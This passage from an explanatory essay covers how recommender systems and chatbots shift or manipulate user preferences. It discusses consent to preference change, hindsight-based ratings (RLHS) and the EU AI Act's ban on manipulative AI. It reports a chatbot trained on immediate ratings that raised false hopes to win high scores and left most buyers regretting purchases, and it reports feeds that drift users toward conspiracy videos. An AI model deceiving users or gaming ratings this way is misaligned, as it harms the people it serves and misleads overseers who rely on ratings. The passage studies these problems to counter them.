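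The method also needs an estimate of what each user would have come to prefer. Developers generally can't get this from experiments alone over more than a single step, so they have to simulate it or make further assumptions. Somebody must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical choice. In their test, they treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty through good service. A critic of habit-forming apps might count loyalty as delicate too.

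### Asking people before they change

None of these methods can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* gives the example of a man who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that preserved his dislike would fail him.

The paper proposes that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user's preferences could describe the change and ask for consent before showing the item. Film ratings similarly warn viewers about a film's content, though not about its effect on them. A recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone wrongly marked as a fan of 1970s musicals could correct it.

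Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin propose judging a shift by the user's own meta-preferences, stated before the shift. This is better than asking her afterward, but they concede that a recommender could change her meta-preferences first. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though they say nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them.

Consent can also fail without any such scheme. The man whose interest in conspiracy videos rose by 0.1 points a day might have agreed to each daily rise but refused a rise of 36.5 points if offered it at the start. It would be safer to ask new users what long-term changes they would welcome, and to store their answers where the system can't alter them. The answers would become less useful over time, because people can't foresee everything they will have good reason to want. Users would also have to trust the forecast,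 which would come from a company that may gain from their consent.

### Rating after the consequences are known

People often rate a chatbot's advice before they find out whether it was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes, because a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next. In their method, a language model simulates what the user would do with the advice and what would happen as a result. The rater sees this outcome before rating the advice, and the chatbot trains on that rating.

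Researchers tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. One chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings made with hindsight. Both sets of ratings came from a language model playing the customer. The researchers gave each person a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and hid the products' features so people had to ask the chatbot about them. Participants rated the chatbot on a 5-point scale, then rated it again after those who had bought a product learned whether it met their requirement.

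| How the chatbot was trained | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots. The ratings made with hindsight agree with a standard that is independent of the sales talk, which can't change a television's resolution. The researchers scored each outcome on whether the purchase met the customer's requirement and how low the price was. By that score, the first chatbot left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, and the second left them better off.

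This is good evidence that knowing the outcome corrects false expectations. It is not evidence about changed preferences, because Liang and colleagues assume in their theory that what the user wants stays fixed, and in their experiment they told participants what to want. A real chatbot might persuade a customer that she never needed 8K resolution. She would then know she had bought an ordinary television and still give a high rating. Bob, too, can learn everything that followed from his conspiracy videos and remain enthusiastic.

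A developer could partly fix this by showing the outcomes to people who have never used the system, because it would not have changed what they want. But they would be judging someone else's life by their own preferences, and might give Bob's videos a low rating only because their tastes differ from his.

### What a person would otherwise have decided

The EU AI Act already contains a test of this general kind. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort the behavior of a person or group, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

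A recent revision of the Act left the ban in place. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. It removed none of the existing prohibitions and added two, which apply from December 2, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

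The ban depends on what a person would otherwise have decided, which is a legal version of the no-system baseline, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that its users are satisfied. This baseline is hard to prove for any one person. But the ban also covers groups, so a randomized experiment might help show that some members of a group would have decided differently, even if nobody could identify them.

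The other conditions exclude many preference changes. The ban concerns decisions, but a person's taste can change over a year without any single decision that a court could examine. A feed that learned by trial and error to change its users might not count as using a "purposefully manipulative" technique if nobody designed it to do so. The condition about informed decisions is also an obstacle in the case of the woman who knows that her app's stories are thin and wants them anyway, because she can make an informed decision to keep reading.

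The requirement of significant harm is easiest to meet when someone loses money or becomes ill. If Bob's videos made no false claims and he lost no money and stayed healthy, a regulator would have to argue that his new taste was itself the harm. The company's best evidence against that would be Bob's own testimony that he likes the videos.
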